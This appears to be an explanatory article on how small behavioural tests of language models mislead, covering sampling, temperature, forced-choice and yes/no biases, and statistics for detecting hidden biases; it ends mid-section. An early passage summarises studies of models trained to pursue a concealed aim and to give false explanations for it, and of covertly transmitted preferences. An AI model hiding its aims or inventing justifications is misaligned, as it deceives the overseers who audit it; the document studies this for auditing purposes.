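# False leads in small behavioural tests of language models: base-rate preferences, forced choices and results that do not replicate

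## What a behavioural probe is and how it can mislead

A behavioural probe is a prompt, or a small set of prompts, whose answers researchers read as evidence of a disposition in a language model. A tester asks the model a question, counts its answers and infers from the count that the model leans one way. Testers often begin with probes because they cost little, run quickly and need no access to the model's internals. Probes are also easy to misread, because the order of the options, a phrase in the question or plain luck can produce a count that looks like a bias. A first count that suggests a hidden bias is only a lead until someone checks it.

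People look for such biases for several reasons. Developers audit models before release because good behaviour in ordinary tests does not reveal what produces it. To study this problem, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked teams of researchers to find it, as described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) put dilemmas about cultural values to twenty models, because a model that is fluent in a language may still give advice based on another society's norms. *Rethinking LLM Bias Probing Using Lessons from the Social Sciences* (Morehouse, Swaroop and Pan, 2025) gives a hiring example, in which an imagined researcher wants to know whether a model that writes and rates job materials would affect the gap between men and women.

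### From probabilities to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. A token is roughly 3.5 characters of English for Claude, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. The model uses the text so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software picks a token at random in proportion to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again.

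A model's reply to a question is one sample from a distribution of possible answers, so a second reply may differ even though nothing in the model has changed. Samples are only comparable if each comes from a fresh conversation. If a tester asks the same question ten times in one chat, the first nine answers become part of the prompt for the tenth. For this reason, Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, tells researchers to repeat their questions across independent sessions.

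Temperature is the setting that controls how much the draws vary. As the programming site Real Python explains, the software divides the scores by the temperature before it applies softmax. With zᵢ for the score of token i and T for the temperature, the probability of that token is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

When only two one-token answers are possible, the odds between them at temperature T are the odds at temperature 1 raised to the power 1/T. If a model gives one answer 90% of the probability at temperature 1, the odds are nine to one. They fall to three to one (75%) at temperature 2 and rise to 81 to one (almost 99%) at 0.5. Lowering the temperature also magnifies small leads, so 55% at temperature 1 becomes about 88% at 0.1. Temperature zero would require dividing by zero, so the software instead takes the highest-scoring token every time, however narrow its lead.

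Testers cannot always choose the temperature. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error for any value other than the default, according to Anthropic's release notes, and a user in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT-5 models* quotes a similar error message. Many recent models also write out reasoning before they answer, and on some of them the user can't turn this off, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*. Each draw then includes the reasoning as well as the answer. The probability of a given final answer is an average over all the reasoning the model might have written. It can't be read from any single token probability, so the tester has to estimate it by collecting draws.

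### How a model acquires a leaning it does not report

Developers first pretrain a language model, adjusting it on a very large body of text until it predicts the next word well. They then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data, and it learns the patterns in that data, including ones nobody intended.

A model can also pick up a preference without any trace of it in the training text. In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) instructed one copy of a small open model always to answer "owl" when asked for its favourite animal. They then trained a second copy, which never received the instruction, to match the first copy's token probabilities on unrelated material. The second copy picked up the preference for owls. They did the same with the soft drink Fanta, as a stand-in for covert advertising. In both cases they kept a version from a point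 in training when the model showed the preference if the topic came up but otherwise mentioned owls or Fanta no more than before. A tester who didn't ask about animals or drinks would have seen nothing odd.

A model can hide a behaviour by giving false explanations for it, as well as by not mentioning it. The model in Anthropic's study was taught that automated graders reward certain behaviours, such as putting chocolate into recipes where it does not belong, and it learned to do them. Without further training, it readily admitted that it was after a high score, so the researchers trained it never to admit this. When asked about the chocolate in a sushi recipe, it then replied that chocolate adds depth of flavour. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) describes a similar procedure, in which researchers first train a quirk into a model and then train it on examples of models withstanding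 attempts to expose them.

A hidden bias, then, is a systematic leaning, specific to the model under test, that the model does not disclose when asked. To show that the leaning is specific to that model, the tester needs a reference model that is as similar as possible but lacks the suspected bias, usually the version before fine-tuning. The tester must also choose how large the difference has to be. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a strict rule, fixed in advance. A model had to show its quirk in more than half of its responses to prompts designed to bring it out. It also had to show the quirk more often than an ordinary model, Qwen3-14B, by a margin whose 95% confidence interval lay wholly above 20 percentage points. The researchers applied the rule to thirteen models from AuditBench, a collection of models with deliberately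 planted quirks. Only seven passed, which shows that even a planted bias does not always stand out clearly from ordinary behaviour.

### Nine Tallinns in ten

Suppose a company has fine-tuned a model to advise people who want to start a business. A tester asks it, "Which is the better city to start a company in, Lisbon or Tallinn?" The tester asks ten times, each time in a new conversation, and accepts only the name of one of the two cities as an answer. The model answers Tallinn nine times and Lisbon once. Has the fine-tuning given the model a bias towards Tallinn?

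The question is a forced choice, which allows only the listed answers, with no tie, abstention or free text. Testers like the format because counting the answers takes no judgement. But a lack of preference between the cities can show up only as a roughly even split over many samples, and only if nothing else in the prompt favours one answer.

In an arithmetic test, a model that tends to pick whichever option comes second will get sums wrong, and the examiner may notice. In a test like that of Didenko and colleagues, both options are legitimate and the score is the share of answers on one side, so the same habit could be mistaken for a value.

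At least five explanations fit the tester's result.

1. Chance. A model that leans neither way will now and then produce nine Tallinns in ten draws, as a fair coin now and then lands heads nine times in ten. The tester who has tried forty pairs of cities and remembers the most lopsided one has given chance forty opportunities.

2. List position or answer label. Tallinn stands second in the question, and the model may be drawn to whatever stands second. If the tester had lettered the cities A and B, a pull towards the letter B could have done the same work, and in neither case would the answer have much to do with Estonia.

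3. The wording. "Start a company" may call up different associations from "set up a business", and "better" leaves open whether taxes, rents or the supply of programmers should decide. The leaning would then belong to this one sentence, and an equivalent question might weaken or reverse it.

4. A preference that comparable models share. If the text that developers use for pretraining often mentions Tallinn in connection with new companies, the version before fine-tuning will favour Tallinn as well, and so may models from other firms. This is a base-rate preference: the leaning is real, but the fine-tuning did not produce it.

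5. A real hidden bias. Something in the fine-tuning taught this model to favour Tallinn, the reference model does not favour it to the same degree, and the model denies or omits the leaning when someone asks about it. Only in this case has the tester found what the audit was for.

Several of these explanations can contribute to the same result. Suppose a shared preference alone would give Tallinn odds of three to one, and being listed second triples the odds of any option. Together they give Tallinn odds of nine to one, or 90%, which would explain the tester's count without any hidden bias. Effects can also cancel out. If fine-tuning had tripled the odds for Lisbon while second place tripled them for Tallinn, and nothing else mattered, the answers would split evenly and the tester would miss a real bias.

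### Repeatable answers and valid ones

If a model answers Tallinn nine times in ten, and about ninety times in a hundred further draws, the result is repeatable. It is valid only if the count measures what the tester takes it to measure, here a leaning towards Tallinn that the fine-tuning introduced. More draws address chance but nothing else on the list. All hundred prompts have the same wording, with Tallinn second, and a preference that other models share will still be there after more draws.

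Lin distinguishes three kinds of repeatability that testers easily confuse: agreement between runs of the same prompt, agreement between prompts that mean the same but differ in wording or layout, and agreement across settings and versions of the model. Ten draws on the Lisbon question measure only the first. A result that is repeatable in all three ways could still be a base-rate preference, since a preference common to many models may well persist when the wording and settings change. Only a comparison with a reference model would show this.

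A stable answer can mislead. Lin cites an earlier finding that some models agree with both "I am an introvert" and "I am an extrovert". A tester who presented only the first statement, even a hundred times, could have got answers that consistently suggested introversion. The more likely explanation is that the models tend to agree with statements.

Temperature zero makes the confusion worse, because it produces agreement between draws mechanically. Suppose a bias towards the second option gives Tallinn 55% of the probability and Lisbon 45%, though the model has no preference between the cities themselves. At temperature 1 the tester would see mixed answers and probably move on. At temperature zero the model answers Tallinn ten times out of ten, which looks like a firm preference but amounts to only one observation. Stored replies can have the same effect, and Lin warns that some custom testing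 software saves an answer and returns it whenever the same question comes in. Didenko and colleagues quote a related warning from the statistician Evan Miller that lowering the temperature may only move the variation from between draws to between questions, where further draws cannot average it out, or may reduce the variation by introducing a bias.

Temperature zero does not guarantee identical outputs either. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a large open model, given the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, produced 80 different texts. All the responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". The responses differed because the server processes many users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in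 which the chip adds up numbers. Because computers round, a different order can give a slightly different sum, which is enough to change the model's choice between two tokens with nearly equal scores. According to *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for grammar and translation, the variation that remains at temperature zero occurs only on the few items where two answers score almost the same.

The engineers at Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant calculations so that the number of requests no longer affected the output, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. This makes software faults easier to find, but it doesn't help with the Tallinn question, because a deterministic model that favours the second option would name the second city every time.

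Two probes can each be repeatable and still suggest opposite conclusions. Morehouse and colleagues compare two earlier studies of gender and occupation. In one, models consistently matched men's and women's names with occupations historically dominated by that gender. In the other, a model gave equivalent scores to résumés of comparable quality under men's and women's names. Both results could be repeatable, because matching names to jobs and scoring résumés are different tasks. The résumé scores are more relevant to someone testing a tool for ranking applicants, because they are closer to what the tool will do, but they still don't establish how it will treat real applications.

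Relying on repeatability can also make a tester miss rare behaviour. If a fine-tuned model recommends Tallinn on improper grounds in one answer out of twenty, a tester working at temperature zero will probably never see it, because the more common answer will come up every time. Didenko and colleagues mention a line of research called Stochastic CHAOS, which defends repeated sampling partly because a single deterministic answer conceals low-probability behaviour. An odd answer that does not recur may have been noise or a rare behaviour that the tester happened to catch.

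## What a small number of answers can show

If the model leans towards neither Lisbon nor Tallinn, and nothing in the prompt favours either, each draw is like a fair coin toss. Ten draws can produce 1,024 equally likely sequences. Eleven contain at least nine Tallinns, and another eleven contain at least nine Lisbons. A split of nine to one or more uneven therefore has a probability of 22/1,024, or about 2.1%. Both directions count because nine Lisbons would have interested the tester just as much.

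This 2.1% is a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the model has no preference. Researchers commonly call a result significant when its p-value is below 5%, so the Tallinn count qualifies as significant. But if the tester tried forty pairs of cities and the model had no preference in any of them, the chance of at least one split this lopsided would be 1 − (1 − 0.0215)⁴⁰, or about 58%. The chance of at least one unanimous ten out of ten would be 7.5%.

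The simplest correction, the Bonferroni method, divides the 5% threshold by the number of questions. With forty questions the threshold falls to 0.125%, which ten draws cannot meet, because even a unanimous result has a p-value of 0.2%. Testers who ask many questions often prefer less strict procedures that control the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false. With either approach, they have to count every question they tried, including those they left out of the write-up.

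### The range of leanings that fits a count

A p-value compares the count with a single possibility, the even split. An interval gives the whole range of leanings that the count leaves open. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, urged researchers to treat evaluations of language models as experiments and to publish a standard error with every score. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate from a sample and the true value. For a question with two answers it is

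SE = √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

where p̂ is the observed share and n the number of draws. A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the observed share to 1.96 above it. If many testers each drew their own sample and calculated such an interval, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true rate.

When nine of ten answers are Tallinn, this formula gives an interval from 71% to 109%, but a share can't exceed 100%. When there is only one answer and it is Tallinn, the standard error is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100% and wrongly shows no uncertainty. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent observations roughly follows a bell curve, and ten observations are too few for that.

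In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested confidence intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT). They simulated 80,000 small evaluations with known true rates and 3, 10, 30 or 100 observations each. Even at 100 observations, nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and smaller samples did worse. Bootstrap intervals, which are calculated by resampling the data, also fell short. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead.

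The Wilson interval contains every rate p for which the observed share lies within 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n) of p. It uses the standard error that each candidate rate would produce, so it does not shrink to zero width when all the answers agree. The exact, or Clopper-Pearson, interval is calculated directly from binomial probabilities. It guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually wider than necessary.

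| Tallinn answers | Simple formula | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 100% to 100% | 21% to 100% | 2.5% to 100% |
| 9 of 10 | 71% to 109% | 60% to 98% | 55% to 99.7% |
| 90 of 100 | 84% to 96% | 83% to 94% | 82% to 95% |

A single answer is compatible with almost any underlying preference. Nine answers out of ten for Tallinn are hard to reconcile with an even split, but they are compatible with an underlying rate of 60%, 75% or 95%. If the model already chose Tallinn three times in four before fine-tuning, the tester has no evidence yet that fine-tuning added anything. Ninety answers out of a hundred would exclude a rate of 75%.

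The simplest Bayesian interval starts by treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. After nine answers of Tallinn and one of Lisbon, the rate has a Beta(10, 2) distribution, whose middle 95% runs from 59% to 98%, almost the same as the Wilson interval.

### How many draws a test needs

Power is the probability that a test gives a significant result when the effect is real. Suppose the model answers Tallinn 60% of the time, and the tester draws ten answers and reports a leaning only if at least nine of them are the same. The test's power is then 4.8%, so it will almost always miss a leaning of this size.

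For a test at the 5% level with 80% power, the usual approximation for the number of draws is

n = [1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

where p₀ is the rate if there is no effect and p₁ the rate the tester wants to be able to detect. Telling 60% from 50% takes about 194 draws. Because the gap between the rates enters as a square, telling 55% from 50% takes about four times as many.

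An audit needs even more draws, because the tester has to compare the fine-tuned model with a reference model, and both counts are noisy. If one model answers Tallinn 60% of the time and the other 50%, the tester needs about 387 draws from each to detect the difference reliably. With ten draws each, even a large difference can easily arise by chance. If the fine-tuned model gives nine Tallinns and the reference model six, Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.30.

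A tester who has many different questions can estimate the difference between two models more precisely by comparing their scores question by question. Some questions raise or lower both models' scores, and subtracting one score from the other removes that shared effect. In an example from Miller, a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' scores reduces the variance of the difference by a third. The number of questions needed is proportional to that variance, so it also falls by a third. Under the same assumptions, detecting a difference of three percentage points with 80% power still takes about 969 independent questions.

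Taking more answers per question helps up to a point. In another of Miller's examples, a test has 198 questions. Taking ten answers per question from each model instead of one lowers the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Taking more than ten would lower it only slightly further, because extra answers don't reduce the variation between questions.

### How likely a lead is to be real

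When a test gives a p-value of 2.1%, the probability that the model is biased also depends on the prior frequency, which is the share of tested hypotheses that are true. The p-value alone therefore does not imply a 97.9% chance of bias.

Suppose testers examine 1,000 suspected biases, of which 20 (2%) are real. With 80% power, they detect 16 of the 20. With a 5% false positive rate, they also get positive results for 49 of the 980 that are not real. So 16 of the 65 positive results, or about 25%, are real biases.

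The testers then run one replication of each positive, with fresh draws on the same prompt. About 12.8 of the sixteen real biases pass again, but only about 2.5 of the 49 false ones do. The share of real biases among the survivors rises to about 84%. Bayes' rule expresses the same calculation in odds:

odds after the test = odds before the test × (power / error rate)

The odds start at 1 to 49. Each positive result multiplies them by 16 (0.80/0.05), so they become 16 to 49 after one and 256 to 49 after two.

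The prior frequency of 2% is only an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it. If it were 20%, a single positive result would reflect a real bias four times in five. The likely strength of the bias also matters, even if the prior frequency stays at 2%. If real biases typically produce a 60% leaning, a nine-to-one split is only 2.2 times as likely with a bias as without one, and a lead like the Tallinn count has about a 4% chance of being real. If they typically produce a 90% leaning, the split is 34 times as likely with a bias, and the chance rises to about 41%.

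Replication is only this effective if the errors in the two tests are independent, and a preference for the second option distorts both. Of the same 1,000 hypotheses, 980 are false. Suppose that for 49 of these, the order of the options or a phrase in the question produces a positive result 80% of the time. After one test and one replication, the hypotheses that pass both include about 13 real biases, 31 of these artifacts and two chance results, so only 28% are real. Repeating the same prompt more times cannot raise that share above 29%, because the artifacts pass each test as often as the real biases do.

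More data can make a tester more confident in a wrong answer. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, took 4,676 contests from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' replies. Three other models judged each contest, using five differently worded prompts. Messing calculated ordinary 95% confidence intervals from one judge and one prompt at a time, and checked how often they contained the average over all fifteen combinations. They did so reasonably often with 100 contests but only 78% of the time with 2,000, because the intervals grew narrower while each stayed centred on the result for its own judge and prompt.

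### Why striking leads shrink on re-test

Testers follow up results that stand out. A count may stand out because the model has a real preference, because of chance, or both. Only the preference can be expected to recur in new answers. If a model answers "Tallinn" 60% of the time and a tester re-tests it because nine of its first ten answers were "Tallinn", the next ten will include six on average, even though the model has not changed.

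Gelman and Carlin (2014) proposed two measures of this problem, which *Enhancing Statistical Inference in Psychological Research via Prospective and Retrospective Design Analysis* describes for psychologists. The Type M (magnitude) error is the average factor by which significant results overstate the true effect. The Type S (sign) error is the probability that a significant result has the wrong sign.

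If the true rate of choosing Tallinn in the Tallinn test is 60%, the real leaning is 10 percentage points away from an even split. Only a split at least as uneven as nine to one is significant, so every significant result shows a leaning of at least 40 points. These leanings average 41 points, about four times the real one. About 3.5% of the significant results wrongly favour Lisbon.

Selection accounts for only part of that factor. The ratio uses the size of each estimate and ignores its direction, so noise alone pushes it above one. *Statistically significant results from low-power analyses* gives an example with 10% power in which the ratio is about 3.5, compared with 1.4 without any filter for significance. For the Tallinn test the unfiltered figure is about 1.5.

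Larger samples raise statistical power, which removes most of the exaggeration in significant results. In simulations in *Accuracy when inferential statistics are used as measurement tools*, significant results overstated the true effect by 12% to 15% at 80% power and by about 5% to 6% at 90%. Simulations in *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* produced less exaggeration when more of the tested effects were real, and more results with the wrong sign when many true effects were close to zero.

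An exaggerated result can also spoil the re-test. A tester who uses the observed 90% in a power calculation will conclude that ten draws are enough for a replication. If the true rate is 60%, the replication will fail more than 95% of the time, and the tester may wrongly conclude that there was never any leaning. It is safer to choose enough draws to detect the smallest leaning that would matter in practice.

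### Draws that share a wording

Suppose the tester writes twenty versions of the Lisbon question and takes fifty draws on each. The 1,000 answers are not independent evidence of what the model prefers, because if one version happens to favour Tallinn, that bias affects all fifty of its draws.

Survey statisticians handle this with the design effect. With m draws per wording,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

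where ρ, the intra-wording correlation, is the share of the variation in the answers that lies between wordings. It is zero if the wording makes no difference, and one if each wording always gets the same answer. With fifty draws per wording and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 15.7, and the 1,000 answers are worth about 64 independent ones. The margin of error around an even split is then about 12 points on either side, where a tester who ignored the wordings would have reported three.

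Extra draws on the same twenty wordings would barely help, because all the draws together can never be equivalent to more than 20/0.3, or about 67, independent draws. Two hundred wordings with five draws each would be equivalent to about 455 independent draws, and a thousand draws on a single wording to about three. This arithmetic applies to claims about the model's view of the two cities in general. If the tester only wants to know how the model answers one exact sentence, every draw on that sentence counts in full.

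Miller corrected for questions that share a passage in DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and the standard error roughly tripled. Miller also warns against counting repeated answers to the same question as answers to separate questions.

In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) checked whether the design effect predicts what happens in real evaluations. One test used school mathematics problems with many variants per template. When a small open model answered 100 problems, one from each of 100 templates, its score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points over repeated selections of problems. With ten variants from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time.

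The simple formula correctly predicted that the spread would grow, but it underestimated the increase. On problems held back for the check, the spread grew by a factor of 3.52, while the formula predicted 2.77. Qiu traced the gap to the limited supply of templates. Picking 100 used up much of the pool, which made the selections unusually alike and the comparison score unusually steady. Correcting for this raised the prediction to 3.49.

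Qiu's most relevant result for behavioural probes comes from a test with forty programming tasks, all from one software project. Intervals that Qiu calculated by resampling whole projects never contained the true score, because there was only one project to resample. Likewise, the answers to a probe with a single wording cannot show how much the wording matters, so that information has to come from other wordings or from earlier tests.

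The value of 0.3 for ρ is an example, and several studies from 2026 suggest that no single value suits every test. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked twelve models to suggest uses for a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 draws per model on each prompt. The choice of prompt explained 36% of the variation in the ideas' originality, and repeated draws from the same model on the same prompt explained 11%. For the number of ideas, the figures were 4% and 34%, so a tester could not have inferred the split for one outcome from the other.

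One badly worded prompt can greatly change an estimate of how much prompt wording matters. Messing found that wording explained only 2.7% of the uncertainty in an average score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Messing left out a fifth prompt because it lacked the instruction to answer with a letter, and the software cut off many of the replies. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the figure from 2.7% to 70%.

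Opinion questions are closer to the probes in an audit. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put ten questions from international values surveys to twelve models. They measured sampling noise by repeating one version of each question ten times, and prompt noise by using thirty system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before the question). The sum of the two was larger than the spread between the models' average answers in 49 of the 117 cases they could measure, so in those cases a single round of questions could not reliably tell a model from the average of the group.

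The two kinds of noise are hard to separate. Nguyen and Ahmad recorded no sampling noise for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and they say that this understates the real amount. They also ran the commercial models at their default temperatures, so the differences between prompts for those models include some sampling noise. *Brittlebench* (2026), a study of how prompt changes affect test scores, has the same problem. Its main analysis has no separate term for variation between runs, so the researchers treat their figure for prompt sensitivity as an upper limit.

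A comparison with a reference model reduces the problem. If the tester puts the same twenty wordings to both models, a phrase that makes both more likely to answer Tallinn by the same amount does not change the difference between them. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models on shared questions. The noise from repeated draws usually exceeded the noise from the choice of questions, so taking more draws per question was often worthwhile. The evidence comes mostly from tests of ability, such as mathematics and programming. A phrase that affects only the fine-tuned model would still change the difference, and the tester would need several wordings to notice it.

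### Behaviour that does not recur

A tester who distrusts small samples can wrongly dismiss a rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something alarming in one conversation, the tester runs the same prompt ten more times, and nothing happens. If the model behaves this way 1% of the time, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in ten re-runs is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. The tester should therefore expect ten clean re-runs even if the behaviour is real. At that rate, the model would do it about ten thousand times in a million conversations on similar prompts.

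A tester needs 299 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs 1% of the time, and just under 3,000 for one that occurs 0.1% of the time. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this arithmetic to public collections of harmful requests that testers use to check whether a model refuses. One such collection, StrongREJECT, has 313 prompts. A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in a thousand would have a 73% chance of passing all of them.

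A sample with no cases of a behaviour still sets an upper limit on its likely rate. If the behaviour has rate p, the chance of missing it in n draws is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. With no cases in 300 draws, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. With no cases in ten draws, the upper limit is 30% by the rule and 26% by exact calculation, so the behaviour could still occur in a quarter of all conversations.

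The limit holds only under certain conditions, which *Bellman Language Models* (2026) explains for a different use of the rule. The tester has to choose n in advance, because stopping at a convenient moment makes the 95% confidence level only approximate. The later conversations also have to resemble the ones in the test, so three hundred clean answers to one prompt guarantee nothing about another prompt.

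A small study can miss rare events entirely. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) tested how models respond when a software tool occasionally fails. At the three lowest failure rates, from one in a thousand down to one in ten thousand, the tool did not fail in any of the ninety batches of up to fifty trials. At these rates, a batch of fifty has at least a 95% chance of containing no failure, so the empty results reflected the number of trials and provided no evidence about the models.

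When estimating how often a behaviour occurs, the tester should leave out the conversation that prompted the re-test, because it was picked out for being odd. That conversation still shows that the model can behave this way, but how much this matters depends on how often an ordinary model does the same. One answer of "Lisbon" in ten is unremarkable, but an ordinary model should almost never commit sabotage, so a single clear case can justify running the test several hundred more times.

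## Experiments on forced choice: position, label and answer word

A question's format alone can produce a lopsided count. If a tester asks, "Would you choose Tallinn over Lisbon?", the model has to answer "yes" or "no", and it may give one of those words more often whatever the question is about. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) reported such a yes-no bias in moral dilemmas, where a model's decision could change when a rewording swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no".

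Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, took up their dilemmas, which set a course of action with better overall consequences against a moral rule. In one test, Huang gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 pairs of questions in the same style. One question in each pair asked about a course of action and the other about its opposite, so a consistent model would never give both the same answer. The share of pairs with two "no" answers was 86 percentage points higher than the share with two "yes" answers.

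Huang's main experiment used twenty dilemmas and ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, tested in 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting. These produced 1.35 million answers at temperature 1, each in a fresh conversation. Several models refused to answer two dilemmas about a vet, so the main results use only the other eighteen.

### Separating a leaning from a pull towards "yes"

Huang asked about each course of action in two ways, "Do you APPROVE" and "Do you OPPOSE", and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. The two prompts form a flip pair. For the two cities, a flip pair could be "Would you choose Tallinn over Lisbon?" and "Would you choose Lisbon over Tallinn?"

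Let p₊ be the share of answers that favour Tallinn when "yes" means Tallinn, and p₋ the share that favour Tallinn when "no" means Tallinn. A real leaning towards Tallinn raises both shares. A pull towards the answer "yes" raises p₊ and lowers p₋. If z stands for the leaning, or stance, and b for the pull of the answer format, then

p₊ = (1 + z + b)/2

p₋ = (1 + z − b)/2

Adding and subtracting these equations gives

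z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

b = p₊ − p₋

Both quantities run from −1 to +1. A positive z means the model leans towards Tallinn, and a negative b means it leans towards answering "no".

Suppose the model says "yes" to Tallinn in 30 draws out of 100, and "no" to Lisbon in 90 out of 100. Then p₊ is 0.30 and p₋ is 0.90, so z is +0.20 and b is −0.60. The pull towards "no" is therefore three times as large as the leaning towards Tallinn. Averaged over both questions, the model chooses Tallinn 60% of the time. Asking only about Lisbon would have put that figure at 90%, and asking only about Tallinn would have put it at 30%.

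### Word, position and meaning

A large b still does not show why the model favours one answer. With the instruction "Answer only with yes or no", a preference for "yes" could come from the word itself, its position as the first option or its affirmative meaning.

To separate the effect of the word from that of its position, Huang reversed the printed order in half the prompts, from "yes or no" to "no or yes". Let W be the bias toward answering "yes" and P the bias toward whichever word comes first. The measured preference for "yes" is then W + P when "yes" comes first and W − P when "no" comes first. Half the sum of these two results is W, and half their difference is P.

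For Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning switched off, b was −0.91 when "yes" came first, which means about 95% of the answers were "no", whether the question asked about approving or opposing. The answer word accounted for −0.70 and the position for −0.21, so the model favoured "no" and, to a lesser extent, whatever came second. These figures come from only 736 of the 1,728 planned sets of matched answers (42.6%), because each of the others had at least one reply that did not parse as "yes" or "no".

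To separate the word "yes" from its meaning, which reversing the order cannot do, Huang replaced the words with letters, as in "A for yes or B for no". The prompts varied whether the question said "approve" or "oppose", whether A or B meant yes, and which letter came first, giving eight versions (2 × 2 × 2). Averaging over all eight cancels out the effects of stance, letter and order, so a consistent model gives an affirmative answer half the time. Huang calls any departure from half "verdict attachment".

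OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, without reasoning, looked almost unbiased in the ordinary flip pair, with a b of −0.08. In the letter version its verdict attachment was +0.42, so about 71% of its answers amounted to "yes". It tended to say both that it approved of a course of action and that it opposed it. Huang got similar results with the labels 1 and 2 (+0.38) and with plus and minus signs (+0.39). This didn't show up in the ordinary pair because "yes" is both a word and a verdict there, and a pull towards the verdict can cancel a pull away from the word. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 mini, both with reasoning off, also had positive verdict attachment in the letter version (+0.26 and +0.22).

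Luna's result depends heavily on how the question is reversed. The main experiment changed only "approve" to "oppose". In a follow-up, Huang rewrote the whole question, as Cheung and colleagues had done. Luna's verdict attachment with letters fell from +0.42 to +0.13, with a 95% interval that included zero. The combined pull of the answer word and its meaning went from −0.03, which is almost no bias, to −0.29, a bias towards "no". Ordinary drift is unlikely to explain the change. When Huang repeated identical prompts to Luna days later, single answers often changed, but the average stance moved by only 0.001. The +0.42 therefore applies to one way of reversing the question, and there is little evidence that it reflects a general trait of the model.

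The choice of letters or numbers as labels can affect a model's answers. With reasoning off, Claude Opus 5 had a label effect of 0.32 when the options were labelled A and B, but only 0.01 when they were labelled 1 and 2. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" shifted models' moral judgements. They concluded that earlier claims about those judgements could not be upheld.

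### A pull towards "no" that depends on the comparison

People answering surveys tend to agree with statements regardless of their content, which psychologists call acquiescence bias. Braun expected language models to do the same. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested five models on nine tasks based on legal texts in English, German and Polish. A neutral question might ask whether a contract clause was "valid" or "void". Other versions allowed only "yes" or "no" and asked whether the clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, or whether the model disagreed.

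In English, the models moved away from agreement. When the neutral question became a yes-no question, answers equivalent to the second option ("void" in the example) rose by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. Braun compared the "no" answers to the "disagree" question with the same neutral count and again found an increase in four of the five models. "No" means agreement in that question, so Braun concluded that the models favoured the word "no" whatever it meant. German and Polish showed no consistent pattern.

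Treating the "agree" and "disagree" questions as a flip pair leads to a different conclusion from the same counts. Someone who thinks a clause is valid should answer "yes" to the first and "no" to the second. Out of 3,394 English items, GPT-4o gave 1,417 "yes" answers to the "agree" question and 1,476 "no" answers to the "disagree" question, so b is about −0.02. For the other four models, b is between +0.20 and +0.30, a pull towards "yes".

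All five models endorsed the proposed statement less often in both versions than in the neutral question. The models may tend to reject whatever the question proposes, or they may have misinterpreted the double negative. Braun used one prompt per condition, so its wording could also explain the result. The study gives good evidence that the format changes the answers, but only weak evidence of a general preference for the word "no".

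### Why close calls are most vulnerable

Huang also measured each model's stance by asking for ratings on numerical scales instead of yes-no answers, with the question phrased in 24 ways. In the median configuration, about 90% of the variation in ratings between versions of the question came from the phrasing and about 10% from repeated sampling. Even at temperature 1, 40% of the repeated prompts that Huang checked produced identical answers every time.

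Comparing the ratings with the yes-no answers showed where the format matters most. If a model strongly favoured one course, both questions in a flip pair gave the same decision. If it was close to undecided, the two decisions often diverged. Huang described this with a logistic curve, which can be written as

p± = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ ± m)/s))

Here θ is the stance from the ratings, m is the model's susceptibility to the answer format, and s sets how sharply its answers change as the stance changes. When s is small, even a slight leaning produces nearly unanimous answers.

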